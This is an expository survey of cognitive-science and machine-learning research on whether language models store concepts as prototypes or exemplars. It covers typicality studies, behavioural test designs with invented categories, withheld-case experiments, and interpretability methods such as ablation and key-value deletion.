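A word's contexts differ largely in meaning, and a single average can lose those differences. Jones treats a word as a category label and each of its contexts as a member of the category. Latent Semantic Analysis and word2vec, a 2013 Google network that learns to predict words from their neighbours, both reduce all the contexts of *bank* to one point during learning. That point mixes the financial and riverside meanings and is closer to the more frequent one.

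Suppose a model has processed *bank* in three contexts about money and one about a river. If (1, 0) stands for money and (0, 1) for rivers, a model that stores only the average represents *bank* as (0.75, 0.25), whatever the next sentence is. A model that stores all four contexts can weight them by their similarity to the next sentence. If a sentence about fishing has similarity 0.8 to the river context and 0.2 to each money context, the river context supplies 96% of the activation under Hintzman's cubing rule. This works only if the cue includes the surrounding words. Given *bank* alone, the model that stores all four contexts would also mix the two meanings.

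Jones compares the word *bank* to an exclusive-or problem because distinct patterns share one label. The comparison is loose, since the two categories in an exclusive-or problem have the same average, while the average of the two meanings of *bank* need not match that of another word. But in both cases, averaging loses the distinction between the patterns. According to Jones, Katrin Erk and Sebastian Padó found in 2010 that keeping separate exemplars produced better paraphrases than the best existing models, because the model could exclude examples of the wrong sense. A model can also separate the senses by storing one prototype for each, as Joseph Reisinger and Raymond Mooney proposed the same year.

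A transformer combines elements of both approaches. It stores one list of numbers for the token *bank* and uses it in every sentence, as word2vec does. Attention then adjusts the activations at that token based on earlier words, so "river" can shift them towards the riverside meaning. Attention draws on words in the prompt rather than remembered training sentences, so this does not make the transformer an exemplar model in Jones's sense. The weights that combine "river" with *bank* may contain a summary of each sense, traces of particular sentences, or a blend that is neither.

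## What do black-box tests reveal about a language model's concepts?

Most tests of a language model's concepts examine whether it sorts and rates things as people do, not whether it stores prototypes or exemplars. The comparison needs a rule that turns something the model produces into a human measure, such as a typicality rating. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, call this rule a *linking hypothesis*. A researcher can ask the model for a rating, compare the probabilities it gives to different words, or measure how close two words lie in the model's *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent words inside it. Ratings and probabilities are outputs, but embeddings are internal, so a study that uses them is not a behavioural test, even if its items come from a psychology questionnaire.

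Shah and colleagues warn that a model may fit human data well under one linking hypothesis and poorly under another. A tester therefore also has to assume a linking hypothesis.

### Typicality in embeddings and in outputs

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared more than 40 models with human typicality ratings for 1,049 items in 34 categories. The ratings came from three classic studies, two by Rosch and one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg. The researchers used the models' embeddings rather than their answers to questions. They calculated the cosine similarity (the inner product after scaling both vectors to length 1) between the embeddings of each item and its category name, such as "robin" and "bird", then checked whether people had rated the items with higher similarity as more typical.

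The match was weak. The rank correlation reached 0.38 for BERT, an older model that learns by filling in missing words, but was below 0.15 for most models that generate text. The embeddings reflected the categories themselves better. The researchers used *k-means*, a standard clustering method, to sort the items into as many groups as people use. Agreement with the human categories averaged about 0.55 at each model's best layer, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

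Comparing each item with a single point cannot distinguish a prototype from a set of exemplars. Cosine similarity is the inner product of embeddings scaled to unit length, so ranking items by their average similarity to every member of the category gives the same order as ranking them by similarity to the mean of the members' scaled embeddings. Shani and colleagues state in a footnote that they do not decide between prototype and exemplar theory.

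They also argue that models compress categories more efficiently than people. Their measure adds two quantities. The first is the information that an item's group gives about which item it is, which is 1 bit for eight items in two groups of four. The second is the items' average squared distance from the centre of their group. The models' clusters had lower totals than human categories. However, these clusters were made with k-means, which is designed to produce groups with small distances to their centres, so they had an advantage on the second quantity. The researchers also calculated the centres, so a low total does not show that a model has stored a centre.

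A model's outputs can match human typicality ratings more closely in some studies than in others. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study in which ChatGPT's typicality ratings were comparable to those of human participants, with values of .60 to .64, and a 2021 study of other models that found correlations of only .24 to .41. The studies used different models as well as different methods, so the linking hypothesis may not explain the whole difference.

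*Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts* (2025) points out that storing exemplars also produces a gradient of typicality, so even a perfect match would fit both theories.

A model could also match the ratings because they were in its training text, which may include Rosch's articles or later works that discuss them. A model trained on the statement that people consider an orange a typical fruit can repeat it without comparing oranges with anything. Shani and colleagues have released the classic ratings in machine-readable form, which makes them easier for future models to learn.

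### Kinds of dog and kinds of fir

Pedrotti and colleagues avoided this problem by testing models on unreleased human data. In 2023, they asked 365 Italian speakers to list kinds of 187 everyday things, such as dogs, firs and drinking glasses. They call the answers "exemplars", meaning kinds such as "labrador", not individual dogs. They then gave eight models the same task. They have since published the data, so newer models may have been trained on them.

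The study uses only the models' outputs. In the first part, the models wrote lists, and on average a third of their answers did not appear in a large collection of Italian web text. The researchers also compared each model's top five answers with the five kinds that people named most readily. The best model, Nemo-12B, matched 24% of them. For dogs, both Nemo-12B and people listed German shepherd, golden retriever and labrador, but the model's other two were beagle and Siberian husky, while people's were dachshund and chihuahua.

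Some of the invented answers followed a pattern. For example, the phrase for a five-armed candelabrum led to a phrase for a thirteen-armed one. This could be evidence of an abstract template with a slot for the number, but a system could also produce the new phrase by altering a single remembered one. *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026), a study of language learning, makes the related argument that pure exemplar models can mimic learners that form abstractions first.

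In the second part, the researchers compared sentences by *perplexity*, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4, and higher probabilities make it lower. For each category, they put the kinds that people named most and least readily into the sentence "X is a type of Y". A model was correct if the sentence with the more readily named kind had the lower perplexity, so guessing would be right half the time.

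LLaMA-3.1-70B did best overall. It was right for 73% of categories where people gave up to five common answers, and for 61% of those where they gave more than ten. It also did better when people had named one kind much more readily than the other (70%) than when the difference was small (59%).

A stored prototype of a drinking glass would be closer to an ordinary tumbler than to a shot glass, and an exemplar store would contain more glasses like the tumbler. Both predict the correct answer, and both predict more errors when two kinds are almost equally familiar. The result might not depend on either, because a sentence's perplexity depends partly on the words that name the kind. A common phrase lowers the perplexity even if the model has no information about how typical that kind is.

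When scored by perplexity, the models also matched a list of kinds to the correct one of the 187 categories 84–98% of the time. They were right only 38–64% of the time when they chose among 12 broader categories, such as plants. The names of the kinds often include the name of the narrower category, as *abete di Natale* ("Christmas fir") includes *abete* ("fir"). The models may therefore have scored higher on the narrower categories by matching words, not because they represent firs better than plants.

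### Knowledge that should change with context

Typicality tests usually ask about a category in general. Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026), in *LECAT*, tested whether a model changes its answer when details change, using 199 pairs of a category and a feature, such as airplanes and "fast". About a quarter of the pairs were national or gender stereotypes from earlier research. Their score compares the probability of the feature with that of the model's most probable next token:

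G = log p(feature) − log p(most probable token)

If a model gives "fast" a probability of 0.1 and its top choice 0.2, G is −0.69. G is 0 when "fast" is the top choice.

The test has three parts. *Memorisation* is the score after the bare phrase "Airplanes are". *Generalisation* requires the score to stay about the same after an irrelevant detail, such as "red", and to fall after a contradictory one, such as "slow". *Contextual flexibility* requires the score to rise when the airplanes have strong engines and fall when they have broken ones. Mun and colleagues checked whether the scores followed the expected order in ten Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and two OLMo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion. They also examined the models' training text but did not read activations or embeddings.

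| "Fast" should score higher after | than after | Share of pairs in the expected order |
|---|---|---|
| strong engines | no detail | 82% in the smallest model, about 50% in OLMo-3-32B |
| no detail (or about equal) | red | 71% in the smallest model, 95.5% in Pythia-6.9B |
| red | broken engines | 45–58% across models |
| broken engines | slow | 10–24% across models |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the models did much worse than chance on the last comparison. One possible reason is that "slow" and "fast" appear together so often in text that mentioning one makes the other more likely.

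The score G can fall even when a word becomes more likely, because it compares the word's probability with that of the model's top choice. Suppose that adding strong engines raises the probability of "fast" from 0.10 to 0.12, but raises that of the top choice from 0.2 to 0.4. G then falls from −0.69 to −1.20. Mun and colleagues validated the score by having another language model judge written completions, and the two measures correlated at 0.88. This supports the score in general, but does not guarantee that it is right about small differences between contexts.

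If a model passed every comparison, that would be some evidence that it does not represent a concept as a bare mean of its examples, though it could still use a richer summary. Suppose half the airplanes the model learned about had strong engines and were fast, while the other half had broken engines and were slow. Their mean has "strong engines" and "fast" at 0.5 each, but does not record that they occur together. A model that stored individual airplanes as exemplars could retrieve the fast ones when the prompt mentions strong engines. Failure would not rule out exemplars, because a model may have stored few sentences about engines or retrieved the wrong ones.

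Mun and colleagues trained 68-million-parameter models on children's stories to control what the models learned. They added sentences about two invented categories, valins, which were poor, and pezzdens, which were fast. For one model, the added sentences were all plain repetitions such as "pezzdens are fast". This model kept the feature after an irrelevant detail in 90% of comparisons, but a strengthening context raised the feature's score in only 3%. For another model, every added sentence gave a context that explained why the feature was present or absent. This model kept the feature after an irrelevant detail in 35% of comparisons, and a strengthening context raised the score in 62%. A mixture of all the sentence types gave the best overall pass rate, but it was only 51%.

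Storing a prototype and storing individual exemplars both predict the pattern after repetition, because the average of identical sentences is the same as each sentence. Any words added to the prompt make it less similar to what the system has stored, whether or not they are relevant.

Every version gave the feature a lower score after a weakening context than after an irrelevant one in at least 86% of comparisons, including the version that saw only repetitions. That version had no weakening contexts for pezzdens in its training data. It may have learned from the ordinary stories that broken things are slow, or the added phrase may have been less like its training sentences. The probes covered only two categories, so the results are clearer evidence of how training data can affect behaviour than of how models store categories in general.

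### Correct definitions and wrong uses

A person who can define a haiku can usually recognise one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether this also holds for language models. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The researchers then asked the models to use the concepts they had defined correctly.

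The models failed at rates of 0.55 when classifying examples and 0.40 both when producing and when editing them. The classification rate is scaled so that guessing scores 1, which means 0.55 corresponds to about 28% wrong answers. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but then wrote a verse that did not follow it. When asked, it correctly said that the words did not rhyme.

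Mancoridis and colleagues use this gap to explain when a test designed for people is valid for a model. They define an *interpretation* of a concept as a function that marks every relevant example as valid or invalid. People hold only a few of the possible wrong interpretations. For example, someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will make the same mistake every time. A short test can therefore be enough if every common human misunderstanding produces at least one wrong answer. Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set of questions that does this a *keystone*.

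Suppose there are only ten poems to classify as haiku or not. There are 1,024 ways to classify them, and one is correct. If people only use the correct way and three wrong ones, two well-chosen poems may be enough to catch all three wrong ones. But if a model could use any of the 1,024, correct answers on those two poems would still leave 256 possibilities, 255 of them wrong. The test would be valid for the model only if it caught every way the model could misunderstand haiku, as it would if models misunderstood concepts in the same ways as people.

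Tests of typicality have the same problem. When a person rates a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, psychologists can choose among a few explanations that fit what they know about human memory. A model could give the same rating by repeating a published table of ratings, an explanation psychologists would not normally consider for a person.

The failure rates come from models released in 2024 and early 2025, so they may not apply to current ones. The researchers also relied on examples rather than a human comparison group to argue that people who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes. More recent work suggests that problems with definitions persist. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports that models recognised terms used in the wrong context but judged definitions unreliably, sometimes rejecting correct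 ones.

A model can also answer incorrectly despite having the ability being tested. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes *competence*, the underlying capacity, from *performance*, its expression on a particular occasion. People often receive instructions and practice trials that models do not. A model may also fail to answer in the required format but assign the correct completion a higher probability than an incorrect one.

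In a second experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues asked a model to produce an example or non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate prompt whether its answer was a valid example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases and o3-mini in about 1.5%. They concluded that models contain conflicting representations of the same idea. But a model with one representation would also contradict itself if it used that representation unreliably, because producing an example of a concept, such as a rhyme, is a different task from checking one.

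*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) proposes that models have separate internal pathways for explaining a procedure and carrying it out. Its opening example is Claude Sonnet 4's claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Separate pathways would explain such errors, but the errors alone cannot show that the pathways exist. The errors also cannot show whether a model represents a concept with a prototype or with exemplars. For example, a model might store the textbook definition of a haiku as a sentence but misclassify poems because it compares them with either a poor prototype or a few badly chosen exemplars.

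### Two limits of behavioural testing

A finite behavioural test may miss the inputs on which two systems differ. For example, models correctly defined some concepts that they then misapplied. Many would have seemed to understand these concepts if they had been asked only for definitions, but further questions revealed their errors.

Suppose two systems give different answers to one prompt in a thousand. A test of 500 random prompts has a 61% chance of missing every difference, and a test of 5,000 has a 0.7% chance. Testers can improve their chances of finding a difference by choosing prompts where they expect one, although a model might behave differently if a prompt looks like a test.

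The other limit is that two systems may give the same output for every input. Anderson's theorem concerns this case, and the machines that store a list and a running total are a simple example. More prompts can solve the first problem but not this one, because there is no difference in output to find. A tester who finds no difference cannot tell whether the outputs never differ or the prompts missed a difference.

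*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the second limit in trained neural networks. Each network draws one image by taking a pixel's position and its distance from the centre as inputs and producing the pixel's colour as output. A tester can observe a network's complete behaviour on the image by querying every pixel, but can't test a language model this completely.

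One of the networks produces an image of a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose images they liked and a program made new ones by altering the networks that produced them. The researchers rearranged this network into layers without changing its calculations. They then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same layers but random starting weights, to produce the same image. They describe the two images as effectively identical.

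The networks were very different inside. Kumar and colleagues drew each unit's activation across all the pixels as a separate image. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and some units corresponded to features such as the eyes or mouth. The trained network had irregular patterns and did not become symmetrical until its final output. They call the trained network's representation *fractured* because it repeats information that could have been stored once, and *entangled* because features that should be separate affect each other.

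The difference became visible in the output when the researchers varied one weight at a time and redrew the image. In the Picbreeder network, some of these changes opened the mouth or closed one eye while the image still looked like a skull. In the trained network, the changes distorted the image and usually broke its symmetry.

Two networks can give the same output for every input but compute it differently. For example, one network multiplies |x| by a single weight w, which it uses for both sides of an image. Another multiplies |x| by a when x is positive and by b when x is negative. If all three weights are 1, both networks output |x| for every x. Raising w to 1.5 changes the outputs at both 2 and −2 from 2 to 3, but raising a to 1.5 changes only the output at 2. A tester who could only choose inputs would not find this difference, because changing weights requires access to the network's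 internals.

The skull networks show that two networks can behave the same way but be organised differently inside. They do not show how often this happens or whether it happens in language models. Both are small image networks, and they differ in shared versus repeated information, not in prototypes versus exemplars. The published figures show only selected weight changes, although the researchers describe these as broadly representative and released the full set.

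Kumar and colleagues also look for signs of fractured representations in language models. In all three trials, GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but gave a total of 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They conclude that it used different internal procedures for the two sums. But unlike the skulls, the sums differ in behaviour, and a single procedure that sometimes misread the numbers could also produce that difference.

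## Which behavioural tests can narrow the choice?

A particular prototype model and a particular exemplar model rarely give the same output for every input, so a tester can look for inputs where their outputs differ.

The case for behavioural tests is strongest when one process has to fit several tests, because Anderson's mimicry depends on freedom to adjust the process. A tester can estimate an exemplar model's sensitivity c from one test, then check whether the model predicts the other results with the same c. A theory that requires c = 0.3 in one test and c = 3 in the next, for the same kind of item, is hard to defend. Language models suit this approach better than people do, because a tester can restart them and read their output probabilities. The approach also works when a language model's owner keeps the weights private.

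Ordinary items are a poor choice for such tests because different strategies often classify them the same way. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used representations derived from language models to sort objects into categories, once by prototypes and once by exemplars. The two strategies were right about 91% and 87% of the time, so they must have given the same answer for at least about 78% of the objects.

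### Tests for an invented category

Suppose a prompt describes imaginary animals by numbers, such as ear length and tail length, and labels each one "dax" or "wug". The prompt ends just before the label of a new animal, so the tester can compare the probabilities of the two names. Invented names limit how much the model can rely on its training. The tester should shuffle the examples and swap the names between runs, because a model may favour the latest example or one of the names. The predictions below use c = 1 and γ = 1 and assume that the model treats 3 as closer to 4 than to 9. The tester can check this assumption with an easy category.

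**One test compares an unseen mean with an old item.** The tester shows the language model daxes at (2, 0), (0, 2), (2, 2) and (0, 0), then asks whether (1, 1) or (2, 0) is the more typical dax. As calculated earlier, a single-prototype model predicts the mean, while an exemplar model predicts the old item unless c is low. But (2, 0) appears in the prompt, so the language model might choose it by copying. The tester can instead use (2, 0.2), which is new but close to the old item. The exemplar model still predicts a preference for it over the mean (average similarity 0.30 against 0.24).

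**Equal means and unequal spread.** The daxes have sizes 4 and 6, and the wugs have sizes 1 and 9. Both means are 5, so a prototype model that stores only each category's mean gives "dax" a probability of 50% for every animal, whatever the value of c. The exemplar model gives "dax" 95% at size 5 and 5% at size 10. A model that stores each category's mean and spread can make similar predictions.

In an **exclusive-or arrangement**, daxes have either short ears and a short tail or long ears and a long tail, and wugs have one of each. As in the human studies, the two categories have the same mean. They also have the same spread on each feature, so a model cannot distinguish them by summarising each feature separately, though it could by recording which pairs of feature values occur together. To rule that out too, the tester can use three features and call an animal a dax if an odd number of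 them are large. Each pair of feature values is then equally common in both categories, so the model needs the combination of all three to distinguish them.

Both an exemplar store and a system that has worked out the rule can learn this three-feature category. Their predictions differ when the prompt leaves out one kind of dax, the animal with three large features. The animals in the prompt that most resemble it are all wugs. If each mismatched feature multiplies similarity by 0.2, the exemplar model gives it only a 16% probability of being a dax, while the rule gives 100%.

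**Deletion of one example.** The daxes have sizes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. The tester deletes one dax, leaves the wugs unchanged, and measures how the odds of "dax" against "wug" change for a new animal. The table also includes a model with two prototypes, one for the four small daxes and one for the large dax.

| Deleted dax | New animal | One prototype | Two prototypes | Exemplar store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
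| 10 | 9 (near) | odds divided by 4.5 | odds divided by 246 | odds divided by 36 |
| 10 | 0.5 (far) | odds multiplied by 4.5 | almost no change | almost no change |
| 4 | 0.5 | no change | odds multiplied by 1.65 | odds multiplied by 0.97 |

Deleting the large dax moves a single mean from 4 to 2.5, which affects every animal. In the exemplar model, deletion only removes one term from a sum. It therefore has little effect on animals of very different sizes and cannot raise the odds of "dax" at any value of c. If a system averages similarities instead of adding them, the odds at size 0.5 rise, but only by 25%.

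| Result | Rules out | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| The model prefers the item near an old one to the unseen mean | One bare prototype | Several prototypes, exemplars |
| It separates categories with equal means and unequal spread | One bare prototype per category | A mean with a spread, several prototypes, exemplars, a rule |
| It learns the two-feature exclusive-or | Any summary of separate features | A record of feature pairs, several prototypes, exemplars, a rule |
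| Deleting the dax of size 10 affects only nearby animals | One mean of all the daxes | Several prototypes, exemplars |
| Deleting the dax of size 4 slightly lowers the odds at size 0.5 | The two prototypes above | Exemplars, smaller clusters |

These conclusions hold only for the processes described above. A model with enough prototypes will pass every test that an exemplar store passes. Results that favour prototypes would count against an exemplar store that adds up similarities, but not against one that computes an average when queried. A score of 50% on the spread or exclusive-or test might only mean that the model failed to learn the task.

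The answer may also depend on how many examples the model has seen. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) describes a single categorisation model that misclassifies exceptional items early in learning, as a prototype model does, and classifies them correctly later. *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models* (2024) fitted prototype and exemplar models to the choices of a neural network called ERMI, and found that the exemplar model's advantage grew as ERMI learned. A tester should therefore repeat each test with short and long lists of examples.

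### Rules, exemplars and withheld cases

In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) used withheld items to study how transformers generalise. Each item had two features. The model saw the combinations AX and AW with one label and BW with another, and then had to label BX. A rule based on the first feature gives BX the same label as BW. Chan and colleagues expected a system that compares whole items to choose each label equally often, because BX shares one feature with AX and one with BW.

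Small transformers trained on artificial data followed the rule completely when the labels were fixed throughout training, so that the weights could store them. The models split evenly between the two labels when the labelled items appeared only in the prompt. Their earlier training had taught them to use examples in a prompt but had favoured neither strategy.

A model that stores prototypes would also give the rule-like answer. If A and B are 0 and 1 on the first feature, and X and W are 0 and 1 on the second, the category containing AX and AW has mean (0, 0.5). The squared distance from BX, at (1, 0), is 1.25 to this mean and 1 to BW. A prototype model with high sensitivity would therefore give BX the label of BW almost every time. The result from the weights counts against a simple exemplar store but does not distinguish a rule from a prototype. An item at (1, −1) would distinguish them,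 because the rule still gives it BW's label, while a prototype model would favour the other category, whose mean is closer.

Chan and colleagues then gave a 70-billion-parameter language model prompts with colour words, shape words and nonsense labels. The model generally preferred colour, so they measured how much more often it used a feature when that feature predicted the label. By this measure, the model was partly rule-like for both colour and shape, while a 1-billion-parameter model showed almost no such effect. Among models trained on artificial data, larger ones were not more rule-like, but training a small transformer on prompts that required a rule made it follow rules in new prompts. This suggests that training data matters as well as size.

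In a later example, ChatGPT gave an answer that no weighted average of the prompt's labels could produce. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) reports that ChatGPT received the pairs Cat 10, Fish 25, Deer 17 and Dog 13, and had to give a number for Bird. It multiplied the number of letters in the word by the first letter's position in the alphabet, added 1, and answered 9. Any weighted average of the four labels would lie between 10 and 25. This is only one transcript, but it shows that an exemplar model of this kind cannot describe everything a language model does with a prompt.

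In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger deletion test on what models learn in training. They trained GPT-2 to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. When they withheld sums at random, the model got all of them right. When they withheld a solid square of 441 sums around 50 + 50, out of about 10,000, the model still answered correctly near the edges but failed in the middle, where no similar sum had appeared in training. The failures disappeared when the square was about 10 numbers wide.

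Training the model to write out each step changed which sums it got wrong. It now failed on sums such as 47 + 48 because no training example contained the tens-column step 4 + 4 + 1. It succeeded on 42 + 43, which needs only 4 + 4. The relevant "cases" were now single steps instead of whole sums.

Hu and colleagues call this behaviour *case-based reasoning*, but say they do not mean that the model retrieves cases from a database. The failures show that correct answers depended on nearby training items. Weights that blend many sums together could produce the same pattern, so the result does not establish that the model stores individual exemplars.

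Models do not always depend on similar cases. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained small transformers to predict rows of ones and zeros in which each new cell depends on three cells in the row before. The new cell is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, the same rule as in the three-feature dax test. Gray withheld the correct output for one of the eight possible patterns. The patterns most similar to it all have the opposite output, and Gray proves that standard methods based on similarity must get it wrong.

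Some of the transformers predicted the missing output correctly. They could learn it indirectly, because a wrong prediction caused errors in later rows that did count during training. Eight of 80 runs succeeded with 50 passes through the data, and 47 of 60 succeeded with 220 passes on patterns that had failed at first. The experiment shows that transformers can go beyond similarity to the given examples, but it doesn't establish that they usually do.

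Training on other tasks can also change whether a model generalises to withheld cases. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) found that adding a little data from a second rule could stop a transformer generalising the first, while adding enough could help. Failure on withheld cases is therefore evidence about a particular trained model, not about transformers in general.

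### Testing which histories a model treats as the same

A different kind of test examines what a model keeps track of. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) bases two measures on the Myhill–Nerode theorem. *Compression* tests whether a model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. *Distinction* tests whether it correctly identifies which continuations differ after two histories that lead to different states.

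Researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. A model trained on shortest routes almost always predicted a legal next turn, and 97% of its routes between new pairs of places were the shortest possible. For a given destination, two routes to the same junction should allow the same further directions. The model's compression score, which measures whether it treats such routes alike, was only 0.10, where 1 is perfect. When the researchers forced detours by replacing 1% of its turns with other legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%.

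A model trained on random journeys scored 0.50 on compression and almost perfectly on distinction. With the same rate of detours, 99% of its routes were still valid. A test of only the next turn would have missed this difference between the models. The problem also appeared in large language models. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle in which the clues fixed everyone's place, but scored 0.21 on compression when different clues left the same arrangements possible.

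The same idea can test whether a language model keeps only a prototype. In the earlier experiment, two groups of people study different items with the same mean. A researcher can instead give one model each set of items in a separate prompt. If the model's answers to later questions differ reliably between the prompts, it has kept more than the mean.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that behaviour can reveal much more when a system pursues goals. Their agent acts in an environment with a finite number of states. For every goal of at most n steps, its success rate must fall short of the best possible agent's by no more than a fraction δ. They show how to use the agent's choices to calculate how likely each action is to lead to each state.

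For example, suppose that pushing a door opens it 70% of the time. A tester offers a robot two goals for its next ten pushes: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. The two goals require different first actions, so the robot's first action shows which it has chosen. A robot that always chooses the likelier goal will prefer "more than k" up to k = 6 and "at most k" from k = 7. The point where it switches gives an estimate of 0.7. In general, if P is the true probability, the error of the estimate is at most

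√(2·P·(1 − P) / ((n − 1)·(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.07. Agents that can achieve longer goals therefore allow a more accurate estimate. Richens and colleagues also tested agents that failed completely at some goals, and still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to partly observable environments.

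The theorem shows what an agent has learned, but not how that knowledge is stored. As with the list and total machines, one robot might record every push and another only the number of openings, and both would make the same choices. Richens and colleagues say their proof does not show how the agent uses its knowledge, for instance whether it plans. They also prove that the choices of an agent concerned only with immediate results need not reveal these probabilities at all. The theorem concerns the effects of actions, so it does not directly apply to a model that only labels animals.

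### Evidence from learning and loss

In *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), the philosopher Gareth Evans argued that patterns of learning and loss can distinguish between theories that agree about everything a speaker currently understands. He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. On one theory, a speaker knows 100 separate facts, one for each sentence. On the other, the speaker knows what each name and predicate means and how to combine them. Both theories give every sentence the same meaning.

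But suppose a speaker learns a new name from a few sentences and immediately understands it with all the other predicates, or forgets a name and stops understanding all ten of its sentences at once. The second theory explains why these abilities come and go together, which would be a coincidence under the first.

A defender of the first theory could match the speaker's behaviour by including a learning process that adds or removes ten facts at a time. But the ten facts would then have a common cause, which is much of what Evans wanted to establish. His argument therefore makes it harder, but not impossible, for the first theory to match the behaviour. The same difficulty arises in the studies of amnesia, where Nosofsky and Zaki explained much of the pattern of loss with one exemplar store and a lower sensitivity.

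For a language model, the closest equivalent is to train it further and see which other answers change. A tester could teach it that one unusual dax is nocturnal. If the model uses a single prototype, the change should spread to other daxes according to their distance from the mean. If it stores exemplars, the change should spread mainly to daxes that resemble the unusual one.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, developed a general test of this kind, the *inductive bias probe*. They start with a hypothesis about which states a model tracks and create many small datasets whose answers depend only on those states. They train the model briefly on each dataset and examine its answers to new inputs. If the model uses the proposed states, it should treat inputs with the same state alike and usually distinguish inputs with different states.

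A transformer trained on simulated planetary orbits predicted positions almost perfectly. It was then trained briefly to predict the forces on the planets. Its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity, and the formula that best described them changed from one sample of solar systems to another. Models trained on the board game Othello tended to treat different positions as alike when they allowed the same next moves. These models had learned enough to predict the next item in a sequence, but they did not use the underlying laws or board positions in new tasks. Because brief training changes a model, a poor result could partly reflect the training method.

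The probe depends only on which inputs share a state, so two ways of encoding the same states give the same result. Vafa and colleagues consider this an advantage over probes that read activations, which can give different results for equivalent encodings of an Othello board. But their test, like the theorem about agents, can therefore identify only the content of a representation, not its format.

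The order in which a model learns things is weaker evidence. *Exemplars in Disguise* re-examines a 2026 study by Jian and Manning, who tracked GPT-2's predictions after different verbs. The model first began to separate motion verbs, such as *go*, from verbs such as *give* and *sell*. It began to separate verbs within each group about 50 training steps later. Jian and Manning concluded that the model learned the abstract classes first.

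*Exemplars in Disguise* (Houghton and Kapatsinski) applied the same measurements to simulated learners that record each verb separately and never share information between verbs. In a version without random noise, the classes still seemed to emerge first in 85% of runs, partly because a difference between classes counted as soon as it was consistent, however small, while differences within a class had to reach a fixed size. In a second version, what seemed to emerge first depended on how strongly single observations affected the learner.

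These simulated learners would fail a direct test of shared knowledge, because training them further on *give* would not change their predictions for *sell*. If the same training changed a language model's predictions for *sell*, that would rule out a completely separate record for each verb, but not a store of exemplars that compares verbs by similarity.

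## Can looking inside a model settle the question?

Researchers who can see a model's activations usually work in three steps. They first train a probe to test whether a piece of information is present. They then remove the state that seems to carry it (*ablation*) to test whether the model depends on it. Finally, they change that state and check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts.

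A prompt might describe five daxes of sizes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, then some wugs, and then ask about a new animal. A probe might recover the daxes' mean size, 4, from the activations at the last example, even if the model never uses this number. In an ablation, the researcher could replace those activations with their average over many other prompts. If the answers get worse, the model used something in those activations, though not necessarily the mean. In a more specific intervention, the researcher runs a second prompt in which the daxes' mean size is 12, copies the state that seems to hold the mean into the first run, and checks whether the model now calls large animals daxes.

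The timing of an intervention matters when distinguishing prototypes from exemplars. As a transformer reads a prompt, it keeps every token's keys and values so that later tokens can attend to them. A researcher can let the model read all the examples, then delete the keys and values for the dax of size 10 before asking about the new animal. Deleting the dax from the text would change a mean computed from the examples, but deleting its keys and values at this point would not change a mean the model had already stored.

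With the same assumptions as in the earlier deletion test (c = 1 and γ = 1), the predictions are:

| What the model uses | Late deletion: odds of "dax" at size 9 | Late deletion: odds at size 0.5 | Replacing a summary formed before the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored prototype | no change | no change | all answers follow the new mean |
| Computed summary (a mean) | divided by 4.5 | multiplied by 4.5 | no effect |
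| Exemplar store | divided by 36 | almost no change | no effect |

The researcher has to delete the keys and values in every layer, and later tokens may already have copied information about the large dax. If deletion changes nothing, the model may have stored a prototype or kept a second copy of the example. Replacing the summary helps separate these cases, because a second copy of one dax should not control the answers for all the others.

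### Why reading the activations is not enough

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* shows why the first step cannot decide between prototypes and exemplars. The researchers gave LLaMA3-70B short descriptions of everyday objects and recorded its activations just before it named each one. They then used two classifiers to sort 962 of these objects into 23 categories, such as animals and food. The prototype classifier averaged the activation vectors of each category's members, leaving out the object being sorted, and chose the category with the nearest average. The exemplar classifier computed the object's exponential similarity to every other object and chose the category with the highest average similarity.

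The prototype classifier was right for about 91% of the objects and the exemplar classifier for about 87%, compared with about 92% and 89% on an older version of the categories. The small lead for prototypes is not evidence that LLaMA3-70B stores them, because the researchers calculated the prototypes themselves by averaging, and the model was naming objects, not categorising them. Both classifiers will work well if the members of each category lie close together. The researchers also warn that language models may not use these vectors when they generate ordinary text.

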